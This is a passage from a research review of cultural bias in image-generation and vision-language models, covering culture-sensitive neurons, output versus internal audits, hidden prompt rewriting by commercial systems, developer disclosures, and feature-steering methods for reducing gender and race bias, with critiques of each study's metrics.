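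They also tested whether CultureVQA agrees with people. Thirty experts and the automatic evaluator each had to pick the one photograph out of four that matched a given cultural element. The experts were right 94.18% of the time and the evaluator 91.57%, compared with 25% for random choice. This suggests that the evaluator recognizes cultural elements well in real photographs, but it is little evidence of how the evaluator handles a generated picture with 16 possible answers.

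In the user study, fifty experts in cultural studies picked the images they considered representative of a culture, assigned images to cultures from a list, and rated how well images fitted a named culture. The new method came first on all three tasks, scoring 77.6 on the rating task compared with 60.4 for the next best method.

The ratings make it less likely that the improvement is only a quirk of the automatic evaluator. But people recognise stereotypes easily, and may even find them representative. The three tasks did not measure whether an image was a cliché, or whether someone from the region would find it familiar or insulting. The study also did not compare the variety in the images with the variety in real life. Researchers could do this by generating 100 images per prompt and comparing how often, say, traditional dress appears in them and in ordinary photographs from the region.

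The choice of groups limits the results too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that 15 regions cover only a small part of the world's cultures and that public image collections underrepresent marginalised communities. The benchmark also assumes that the language of a prompt shows which culture the user wants. Someone in Peru who writes in Spanish may not want a picture that looks Spanish, and an Arabic speaker in Berlin who asks for a milk jug may not want one in any particular cultural style.

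### Culture-sensitive neurons in vision-language models

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) separates culture from language in three models that answer questions about pictures but don't generate them. The questions come from CVQA, a dataset that labels each picture with a country and a language. One picture shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and unrefined sugar. All the questions were in English, so a neuron could not be counted as culture-sensitive just because it responds to Marathi or Bulgarian.

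They recorded how often each neuron was active on questions about each of 25 cultures, counting only questions the model had answered correctly. Then they ranked each neuron by the difference between its activity rate for the highest culture and its rate for the next highest. A neuron that is active on 30% of Bulgarian questions and 12% of questions about the next highest culture has a margin of 18 points and counts as Bulgarian. A neuron that is active 80% of the time on every culture has a margin near zero. The scoring in *Where Culture Fades* does not make this comparison.

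For each culture, they switched off the selected neurons, which made up at most 1% of the total, and asked new questions. They did this for the culture that the neurons belonged to and for the others. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Neurons of the same culture off | Neurons of another culture off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
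| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

In Qwen and Pangea, the damage was mostly limited to the matching culture. This is better evidence of specificity than a comparison with random neurons, because the neurons for other cultures were selected in the same way. The result for LLaVA is weak. With a different selection method, its accuracy fell by 4.43 points on the matching culture and 4.44 points on the others, so the selected neurons mattered to the model but were not specific to a culture. Using only random neurons as a control could have made them look like culture neurons.

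The effects are also small. There are about 200 test questions per culture, so a drop of 5.52 points in Qwen means roughly eleven fewer correct answers. The model normally gets about 60% right for a typical culture, so most of this ability must lie in other neurons or in parts that Zhao and colleagues didn't examine, such as the attention layers and the network that processes the picture. They also don't claim that the neurons respond only to culture. If many of the pictures from one country show sweets, a neuron that responds to sweets could pass the test for culture neurons.

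Where these neurons tend to be in the network is unclear. Zhao and colleagues mention the middle and late layers in their introduction, but their detailed results for Qwen show concentrations in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28. The pattern also varied with the selection method, so it is too early to call any one layer the culture layer.

A neuron that matters for recognising tilgul in a photograph may not matter for drawing it. But the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a successor to one of the models in this experiment, as its text encoder. Researchers with access to the weights could switch off the Indian neurons in that encoder, request pictures of a plate of tilgul and a plate of Turkish sweets, and see whether only the picture of tilgul changes.

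## Auditing cultural associations when the model cannot be opened

OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their leading image models, so outside auditors can't switch off a group of neurons to find out why ChatGPT draws a particular kind of wedding. They have to work with what the developer lets them see.

### What each kind of access can show

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, such as weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its data, code, documentation and internal test results.

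An auditor can have one kind of access without another. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, so an auditor could patch every layer of a model without knowing which photographs it learned from.

Some image systems also offer an intermediate level of access, in which auditors can see the text sent to the image model. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, explain that many commercial systems first send the user's prompt to a language model, which expands, translates or otherwise changes it. The image model receives only this revised prompt. Users usually can't turn the rewriting off. The websites don't show the revised prompt, but some developers return it through their programming interfaces (APIs).

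The table uses the earlier example of Ruvia, an invented country where most couples marry in white but an image system shows nearly all of them in red robes.

| What the auditor can see | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | How often red robes appear | Which part of the system adds them |
| Revised prompt | Whether the language model wrote "red robe" into the prompt | What the image model would draw without those words |
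| Text embeddings | Whether the encoder places "Ruvia" close to "red robe" | Whether the image network makes use of this |
| Activations and weights | Which layers the robe depends on | What the rest of the product does to the prompt |
| Training data | How many captioned pictures of Ruvian weddings show red robes | How much of this pattern the model learned |

For a closed system, the items in the last three rows are usually unavailable. Access to open models also varies, because some developers publish the weights but not the training data. Cetinic notes that anyone can explore LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, so a researcher could count how often the words "Starry night" accompany Van Gogh's painting in it.

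### Audits of the finished images

*Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) reviews several output audits. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that combined identities such as occupation, ethnicity and gender, ran captioning models on the results, and grouped the images by visual similarity. *ViSAGe* (Jha and colleagues, 2024) added pictures of identity groups to an existing text dataset about them, and found that models tend towards stereotypes of nationalities. Later audits follow the same basic plan, but cover more countries or subjects and score the images better.

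*Exposing Blindspots* (Oh, 2025) covers five open models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. Oh's team generated images of 36 subjects, such as houses, desserts and farmers, for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. They asked for a traditional version of each, a modern version, and one with no period specified. They also used prompts that named no country, to see what the models draw by default.

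To compare countries, the study used CLIP to turn each image into a vector, grouped each model's images by similarity, and checked whether two countries' images fell into the same groups. Images from prompts that named no country were most similar to those for the United States, with an average score of 0.892 and little variation between models. These default images also leaned modern in all five models, as the American ones did. Together, the results are good evidence that these models default to American imagery.

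The next highest scores, 0.888 for China and Korea and 0.864 for Kenya and Nigeria, are harder to interpret. The team reduced each CLIP vector to two numbers before grouping the images, which may have discarded the details that distinguish Korean clothes from Chinese ones. Some of the apparent confusion between these countries could therefore come from the measurement.

The team also tested whether editing models can correct a picture's culture. They gave the same instruction five times in a row, such as to make the image represent a traditional house in Kenya. Over the five rounds, raters from the countries concerned, who judged only images of their own country, gave the pictures sharply lower scores. An audit that relied only on CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text, would have missed this decline because CLIPScore stayed flat or rose slightly.

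As an alternative, the team built a metric that looks up the subject on Wikipedia, turns the text into yes-or-no questions, and has a vision-language model answer them about the image. Given four versions of a picture, it picked the same best version as the raters 73.8% of the time and the same worst version 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. However, the raters tended to prefer the unedited image and dislike the later ones, so always picking the first version as best and the last as worst might also have done well. Comparing the metric with that rule would show how much the metric's choices reflect cultural knowledge.

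### Asking the people depicted

Some researchers base their studies on how the people depicted judge the images. Qadri and colleagues (2023) did this for South Asia in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, which Urman and colleagues cite as evidence of cultural misrepresentation and Western defaults. Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how people of different nationalities and gender identities experienced Stable Diffusion's images.

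Raters from the region help most with errors that look fine to outsiders. Oh's team shows examples such as Indian weddings in the wrong style, Korean images with misidentified clothes, and safari scenes for Nigeria. CLIP might score such a wedding image highly because it looks festive and Indian, but an Indian rater would notice the error. People from the region can also judge whether a picture is insulting. CultureVQA, which rewards recognisable images, doesn't measure this.

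Using local raters still leaves open who can represent a culture. A person from Lagos may be a poor judge of a wedding in Kano, another Nigerian city. Oh's team acknowledge that country labels hide minorities, regional differences and diasporas. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses countries as a practical stand-in for culture. It treats them as contexts for evaluation instead of fixed identities, and defines success as a culturally plausible image for a given prompt, without assuming one correct depiction. This avoids penalising an image of a Ruvian couple marrying in white, but it can miss a stereotype, because each red robe is plausible on its own and the pattern appears only across a hundred images.

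### The prompt that users don't see

Hidden prompt rewriting began partly as a way to reduce bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists it among the model's safeguards. According to UX Magazine's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*, OpenAI wanted rewriting to make prompts more descriptive, remove the names of public figures and vary the people shown, who had been mostly white, young and female. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged rewriting could introduce its own biases.

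Urman and colleagues tested this with 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", in 14 areas that include housing, politics, policing and advertising. They submitted each one in English without a place. They then submitted it for 31 combinations of place and language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. This gave 8,960 prompts, which they sent to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They describe the examples below as randomly selected:

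| System | Original prompt | What the rewriting added |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | An opposition politician in Australia | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| DALL-E 3 | A person doing sports in Egypt | The Nile, with pyramids in the background |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | A lawyer in Finland | Snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | A party in Ukraine | Embroidered shirts and yellow-blue ribbons |

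**How much does naming a place change the revised prompt?** A sentence encoder turns the revised prompts into vectors, and the Contextual Markedness Score compares the version without a place to the version with one:

$$\text{CMS} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{no place}},\, e_{\text{place}})$$

A cosine of 0.75 gives a score of 0.25. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next at 0.24 to 0.35. Prompts about Finland in Finnish scored highest, at up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, followed closely by those about the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers conclude that the systems treat the United States as closest to normal and mark non-Western and non-English-speaking places more heavily. Because Finland is a Western country, "non-Western" alone is too simple a description of the places that score high.

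The researchers point out that a high score isn't bad in itself, because a living room in Italy should differ from one with no country specified. Language may also explain part of the gap. The baseline prompts were in English, as were those for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia and one of the two sets for India. All the others went through at least one translation. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English, which the researchers machine-translated back into English.

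**Does the rewriting use the same few words for everything?** The Cultural Flattening Score averages two shares. Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts whose rewriting contains at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

The three Swiss sets scored above 0.48 in every system, and prompts about Finland in Swedish scored 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. In these cases only 15–22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared for 77–96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

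The ranking depends on how one combines the two shares. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence together with high spread indicates flattening, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise imbalance. But the ordinary average doesn't penalise imbalance. A place with shares of 0.18 and 0.90 scores 0.54, while one with 0.40 and 0.50 scores 0.45. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, gives 0.40 and 0.45, which reverses the order. The high spread for Switzerland and Finland is striking on its own, but their place at the top of the combined ranking is less secure.

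To check for stereotypes, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and system. They found "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic" for Egypt, "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe) for Saudi Arabia, and "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus" for Mexico. These words also appeared for prompts that weren't about history or festivals. The researchers used their own judgement to decide what counts as a stereotype. They came from many countries but don't claim to speak for all the places they tested.

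Some distinctive words are not clichés. DALL-E 3's list for China, for example, includes the names of ethnic groups such as Han, Hui, Zhuang and Tibetan. These names may appear because OpenAI wanted the model to depict more varied people. If so, an attempt to increase diversity also raised China's score.

### From the revised prompt to the picture

Changes in the text matter only if they affect the image. In all three systems, images tended to change more when the prompt text had changed more, with rank correlations of 0.27 for DALL-E 3, 0.28 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.50 for Imagen 4. On average, 33–46% of the words that best distinguished a place's images were also among the most distinctive words in its revised prompts. The rest, more than half, might come from the image model.

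To find out what the rewriting causes, Urman and colleagues took original and revised prompts from GPT-Image-1.5 and gave both to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two open models that don't rewrite prompts. They kept all other settings the same and had a vision-language model describe the images. The distances below are medians, and measure how far the descriptions are from those for prompts without a place:

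| Model and place | Distance, original prompt | Distance, revised prompt | Change in flattening score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 2, United States | 0.529 | 0.627 | +1.2% |
| Flux 2, United Kingdom | 0.588 | 0.698 | +51.5% |
| Flux 2, Australia | 0.583 | 0.660 | +9.2% |
| Flux 2, India | 0.692 | 0.743 | +2.0% |
| SDXL, United States | 0.601 | 0.647 | +6.6% |
| SDXL, United Kingdom | 0.647 | 0.708 | +33.7% |
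| SDXL, Australia | 0.691 | 0.707 | +22.5% |
| SDXL, India | 0.775 | 0.780 | +3.6% |

The distance rose in every row, and every increase was statistically significant except the one for India in SDXL. The added content was often stereotypical. In Flux 2, none of the descriptions of Australian images mentioned a desert when the images came from original prompts, but 14.3% did when they came from revised prompts. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only after rewriting, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. For India, the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

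This is strong evidence that rewriting prompts can put stereotypes into a picture. It doesn't show that rewriting affects non-Western places more, because India is the only non-Western place in the test and its images, which were already the furthest from the default, changed the least. The evidence that prompts are rewritten differently for non-Western places comes from the text of the revised prompts for all 31 combinations, not from pictures.

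Several flattening scores in this experiment exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so they are probably sums. The percentage changes would still be correct, but the scores aren't comparable with those for the revised prompts.

A smaller test with prompts about Switzerland separated the effects of rewriting and translation. Rewriting added lederhosen and fondue. Lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria, so the rewriter seems to have introduced an inaccuracy as well as a stereotype.

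The researchers used SDXL and Flux 2 in place of the image model inside GPT-Image-1.5, which may respond differently to the same words. They also had to choose the language model that rewrote the prompts, a small one called gpt-5.4-nano, and they put "Generate an image of this:" before every prompt. ChatGPT may rewrite prompts differently.

### Why images alone don't reveal the source

The argument that an output audit can't trace an association to one part of a system has four steps:

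1. A deployed image system has several parts, including a prompt rewriter, a text encoder, an image network and filters.
2. More than one of these parts can introduce a cultural association.
3. Two systems can therefore return the same images for the same prompts, although the association comes from different parts.
4. An output audit sees only prompts and images, so it can't tell the two systems apart.

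There is good evidence that several parts of a system can be responsible. Struppek and colleagues showed that a single Korean letter changes pictures through the text encoder. Prompt rewriting adds the kangaroos, but the bindis appear without it. For the third step, suppose one system's rewriter adds "red robe" to every prompt about a Ruvian wedding, while another system has no rewriter and its image model itself associates these weddings with red robes. Both systems return red robes in 96 of 100 images. Retraining the image model could help in the second system but not in the first, where the image model is only following its prompt.

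The conclusion holds for a fixed set of prompts, but auditors can choose prompts likely to affect the system's parts differently. If a long, detailed prompt leaves the rewriter little to add and the red robes still appear, the image model becomes the more likely source. This doesn't prove that the image model is responsible, because the auditor can't see what the rewriter did. Struppek and colleagues found their letter effect in DALL-E 2 from its images alone, but needed Stable Diffusion's weights to trace it to the encoder.

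Filters also affect which images are available to judge, so an audit that scores only the images it receives would miss differences in refusal rates. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, 66% of those about Taiwan and 50% of those in Russian about Russia, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking places.

Mandal and colleagues tried to separate the parts without looking inside the image network. They studied gender instead of culture, but the method could apply to either. They measured how strongly CLIP's vectors link a word such as "nurse" to male or female words, then made the same measurement on images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. What they call diffusion bias is the difference between the two sizes:

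$$\delta = \big|\,|II| - |TT|\,\big|$$

Here $II$ is the score for the images and $TT$ the score for the text. For DALL-E 2, $\delta$ was 0.06 for nurses and 0.00 for doctors, which they interpreted as the image stage adding bias for nurses but none for doctors. The formula does not account for the direction of the bias, though. If the text leaned male by 0.05 and the images leaned female by 0.05, $\delta$ would be 0 even though the image stage had reversed the association. They used several public versions of CLIP, none of which is the OpenCLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2. The results are therefore only a rough guide to what either system does internally.

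### The case for judging the images anyway

People see stereotypes in a model's images, and it makes no difference to them which layer a stereotype came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box access gives concrete evidence about a specific system, and queries are easy to repeat many times. The same test also works on a U-Net, a transformer or a model whose design is secret.

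Looking inside only one part of a system can be misleading. Someone who examined only SDXL might conclude that it doesn't put kangaroos in everyday Australian scenes, but a product that first ran prompts through GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter would draw them. Internal measurements can also disagree with the images, as when SCALEX suggested that Stable Diffusion treats chefs more evenly than doctors. Because feature labels are unreliable too, an internal audit can easily report a bias that no user encounters or miss one that many do. Urman and colleagues conclude that auditors need to test the system as people use it, not just the image model.

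*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This is too strong for image systems, since the API and the website can use different prompt rewriters and developers replace models often. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026, so the study's results for that model are already out of date.

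Output audits should come first because they show whether there is a problem worth tracing. Fixing a problem requires access to the model's internal parts.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) mainly concern images that break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI tested version 2.5 with prompts designed to produce sexual, hateful, violent or otherwise forbidden images, and 1.09% of them got an unsafe image past the main model's safeguards. Neither card includes a test of cultural accuracy, stereotypes or default appearance. The September card describes the training data in one paragraph, as a mixture of public, licensed and user-provided or human-made material, with no breakdown by language or region.

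OpenAI used to disclose more about cultural bias in its image models. According to The Decoder, it acknowledged that DALL-E 3 usually favours Western culture when a prompt doesn't specify a culture. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, reports that OpenAI's 2025 document on GPT-4o image generation compared the demographic variety of the model's images with that of DALL-E 3's. Index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode enabling real-time web search* reports that OpenAI claims to have addressed Western bias in Images 2.0, but the system card includes no measurement to support this. OpenAI may have tested this internally, but outsiders can't check.

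Google's disclosures have similar gaps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports how people rated the model's visual quality, editing and infographics. It lists known limitations such as blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but none about cultures. For the training data, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

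Newer systems also do more with a prompt before generating an image. In its thinking mode, Images 2.0 can search the web and reason about a simple prompt first. A search for Ruvian weddings might correct a stereotype, or reinforce it by returning mostly tourist photographs of red robes. The Next Web reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the model uses diffusion, so outsiders don't know which methods developed for open diffusion models would apply to it.

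### What access auditors would need

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than queries alone, and that auditors should state which access and methods they had. Reporting this takes little effort and would make cultural audits easier to compare. For example, a score for "GPT-Image-1.5" means little unless the reader knows which language model rewrote the prompts.

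Auditors can trace a stereotype to the prompt rewriter without access to the model's weights. If a developer showed them the revised prompt and let them switch rewriting off, they could repeat the SDXL and Flux 2 comparison on the developer's image model. If the system searches the web first, they would also need to see the search results. Auditors would still need white-box access to find the source of a stereotype within the image model, but a developer could grant this to selected auditors without publishing the weights.

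At least one developer has stopped disclosing revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image system in their study, but around March 2026, before they could collect the data, its API began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

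## Steering features to change an image or reduce bias

Someone with a model's weights can try to correct a stereotype as well as trace it. One way is to steer the model while it generates an image, by adding a direction to its activations or changing the strength of a few features. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a developer can turn it on for some prompts and off for others.

### Four tests of an edit

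A successful edit has to pass four tests. For an edit that adds a smile, they are:

1. **The target changes.** People who weren't smiling now smile.
2. **The rest stays.** The picture still shows the same person, at the same age, in front of the same background.
3. **The effect holds across prompts and seeds.** It works on more than the pictures chosen for the paper.
4. **The user can control the strength.** A weaker edit gives a slighter smile.

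An edit that passes one test may still fail the others. Replacing everybody with the same smiling woman passes the first test on every prompt but fails the second, which an edit that does nothing would pass perfectly.

### Scoring the change and its side effects together

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, combine the first two tests in one number, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{non-target}} + \epsilon}$$

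A classifier scores each face on 40 attributes before and after the edit. $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average size of the change in the target's score, $\Delta_{\text{non-target}}$ is the average size of the change in all the other scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If an edit changes the smiling score by 4 and the other scores by 1 on average, the EPR is 4.

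CASL itself is a way of finding the SAE feature that matches a given concept. He and colleagues trained an SAE on the U-Net bottleneck of a model that generates faces without a prompt. They then trained a linear layer to turn the feature strengths into a change in the activation that brings the picture closer to a phrase such as "smiling face", as measured by CLIP. The feature with the largest weight in this layer counts as the smiling feature. They steered with that one feature on 32 faces per attribute and compared the results with five editing methods:

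| Attribute | EPR, CASL | EPR, best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Beards | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 |

CASL came first every time, but the scores vary so much from face to face that only the lead for smiling looks substantial. The edit for a big nose changed the other attributes almost as much, on average, as it changed the nose.

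The ranking also depends on the classifier, which in the table is ResNet18. With each of three other classifiers, SwiftEdit, a text-based editing method, outscored CASL on smiling, in one case by 4.52 to 3.24. With one of the three, faces that went through the whole process without any edit scored 0.91 for a big nose, slightly more than any actual edit. He and colleagues recommend using the EPR only to compare methods under a fixed classifier, but the ranking can still change depending on which classifier is chosen.

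The EPR formula ignores the direction of a change, so an edit that removed smiles would score as well as one that added them. It also averages the side effects over 39 attributes, which can hide a large side effect. Suppose an edit changes the scores for smiling and gender by 4 each, and the other 38 scores by 0.5. The average side effect is 0.59 and the EPR is 6.8, although the edit changed gender as much as the smile. The formula can also score a good edit too low, because the 39 attributes include raised cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, which are part of a natural smile.

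He and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit. With one feature, the smile and the side effects grew together, so the EPR for smiling stayed nearly constant. With several features, the EPR fell as the strength increased. However, a classifier that used 16 features recognised smiling faces 99.3% of the time, compared with 67.1% for one that used a single feature. The information about smiling is spread over many features, even though the cleanest edit used only one.

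### Bias features in a U-Net

An edit that changes a person's apparent gender can also change how often a model draws men and women. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with a method called DiffLens:

1. They train an SAE on the U-Net's bottleneck, with 32 active features at a time.
2. They train a small classifier to predict an attribute, such as gender, from the bottleneck activation.
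3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to the prediction and keep the top 30.
4. During generation, the program picks a class at random, such as "female", and multiplies the strengths of its features by a fixed number. For gender this number is 1.4 to 1.5, and for old age it is 3.

The contribution of feature $i$ in step 3 is

$$S(s_i) = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(s' + \alpha(s - s')\right)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

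$F$ is the predicted probability of the class, $s$ contains the actual feature strengths, and $s'$ contains the baseline strengths, which can all be zero. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and a baseline of 0. The calculation gradually raises all the features from their baselines to their actual strengths. At the start, one more unit of this feature would add 0.1 to the probability, and at the end it would add 0.3. If the average increase per unit is 0.2, the feature's contribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

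Shi and colleagues tested DiffLens on Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a face of a" followed by doctor, firefighter, nurse or receptionist, and generated 500 images for each. Their fairness discrepancy is the distance between the groups' shares of the images and an equal split. It is 0 when the groups are balanced and about 0.57 for a 90/10 split between two groups. The unedited images had an FID of 120.1.

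| Attribute | Discrepancy, unedited | Discrepancy, DiffLens | FID, DiffLens | Discrepancy, best other method | FID of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 112.8 | 0.050 | 161.5 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 99.2 | 0.052 | 113.8 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 119.9 | 0.175 | 128.3 |

The gender split changed from roughly 90/10 to 53/47. Race remained far from balanced, and two other methods did much better on it. On a model that generates faces without a prompt, DiffLens reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.226 to 0.002, but the race discrepancy only from 0.718 to 0.447.

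The FID may be lower because the edited set of doctors is more varied, even if each picture is no better than before. The reference images are photographs of many different people, so a more varied set resembles them more. The CLIP similarity between each image and its edited version is more informative about what stays the same. It was 0.85 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.91 for race, but the high value for race may only reflect how little that edit did.

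The balance comes from the random choice in step 4. If the edit reliably produces whichever gender the program picks, picking each gender equally often gives a balanced set of images. The experiment therefore shows how well the features control apparent gender in these four occupations. Steering doesn't remove the model's bias, which returns when the steering stops.

The results depend heavily on how features are selected. When Shi and colleagues chose SAE features on the face model by how strongly they activated, instead of by their contribution, the gender discrepancy rose from 0.226 to 0.303. Choosing neurons by their contribution, without an SAE, reduced it to 0.072 but increased the FID from 33.4 to 41.7. The first result is a reason for caution about *Where Culture Fades*, which chose its culture features mainly by how often and how strongly they activated.

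Shi and colleagues found individual features for short hair, moustaches and the angle of the head. A feature for heads turned to the side was associated with both gender and age, because such poses often appear in the model's pictures of older men. Strengthening the features for Black people often produced short hair. An edit like this could even out the number of people in each group while making the members of a group look more alike. The fairness discrepancy would not measure this similarity, because it only counts the people in each group.

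### FairFlow's few layers

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck to steer, so researchers have to choose layers another way. Chen and colleagues' method, FairFlow, steers the layers that stood out in their activation patching. In FLUX.1-dev, these were layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, out of 57. In Stable Diffusion 3, where the scores had less distinct peaks, they chose the six highest-scoring layers (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22).

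They then examined attention in these layers. In the earliest ones, which they think set the coarse structure, attention covers the whole image. Image positions draw most on the word for gender or race at layer 18 in Flux and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3. The late layers seem to spread the result across the image. Layer 26 in Flux shows little attention of either kind, and the researchers guess that later MLPs process what it contributes. These roles are plausible, but attention patterns are only correlational evidence. Layer 18's role has some independent support, because it appears to be the block that Butt and colleagues could not remove from FLUX.1-schnell without losing attributes such as curly hair.

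The tracing used prompts that name the gender or race, so it shows which layers help the model follow such a word. The model's default for "a doctor" might arise elsewhere. In a separate experiment on Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues compared the text vectors for a neutral occupation prompt with those for a stereotypical version and one that goes against the stereotype. The neutral vectors quickly moved closer to the stereotypical ones. The researchers suspect a loop in which the emerging picture changes the text vectors, which then strengthen the stereotype in the picture.

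Steering only the image positions moved the text vectors away from the stereotype, so the image clearly influences them, and this part of the loop has good support. But the original drift toward the stereotype could also come from associations that the text encoders had already supplied. Blocking the flow of information from image to text would distinguish between the two explanations.

### How FairFlow learns and applies its directions

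For each attribute, Chen and colleagues learn one vector $c$ per chosen layer. They run the model on a source prompt, on a target prompt that differs in gender or race, and on the source prompt with the vectors added. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{layers}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{output}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{length}}$$

The first term measures how far the steered activations are from those of the target prompt at the chosen layers. The second does the same for the network's output. The third penalises long vectors, which tend to pick up differences in background or lighting.

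During generation, the program adds the vectors at image positions only, and only while $t$ falls from 1.0 to 0.7, when the picture is still mostly noise. It then shrinks or stretches the result to the activation's original length:

$$\tilde h = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h + \alpha c\rVert}\,(h + \alpha c)$$

If the activation is (0, 5) and $\alpha c$ is (12, 0), their sum is (12, 5), which has length 13. Rescaling it to the activation's original length of 5 gives about (4.6, 1.9). The second number drops from 5 to 1.9 even though $\alpha c$ adds nothing to it, so strong steering also weakens whatever else the activation contained.

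The researchers used 30 occupations to find the layers and learn the vectors, and tested the result on 100 others. The prompt was "a photo of a face of a" followed by the occupation, with six seeds each. A face classifier sorted the people into groups, and the fairness score was

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lvert p_i - 1/k\rvert}{2(1 - 1/k)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $k$ the number of groups. A score of 1 means equal shares. With two groups, the score is twice the share of the smaller one, so an 80/20 split scores 0.4.

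| Model | Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Best of four others | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.323 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Best of four others | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.508 |

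FairFlow had the highest fairness scores on Flux for gender, race, and the two combined. On Stable Diffusion 3, it led only on race. Fair Diffusion, which adds instructions to the prompt, did better on gender but badly damaged the images, reducing their MUSIQ quality score from 0.749 to 0.484, while FairFlow reduced it only to 0.739. Weak Guidance, which adds the attribute to the text embedding, scored higher than FairFlow on fairness, prompt match and image quality for gender and race combined.

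A gender score of 0.600 corresponds to a 70/30 split, which is still far from equal. But if the researchers scored each occupation separately, with six images each, choosing the gender in each image by coin toss would give an average score of only about 0.69, so 0.600 may be better than it sounds.

### How much the choice of layers matters

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method on Stable Diffusion 3:

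| Version | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Difference between activations, no training | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.134 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Chosen layers, higher strength | 0.621 | 0.598 | 0.336 |
| Chosen layers, normal strength | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

They take the lower scores for random layers as confirmation that bias is concentrated in the chosen layers. But steering random layers still achieved 65–72% of the improvement and produced images that matched the prompts slightly better, so many other layers also work for steering.

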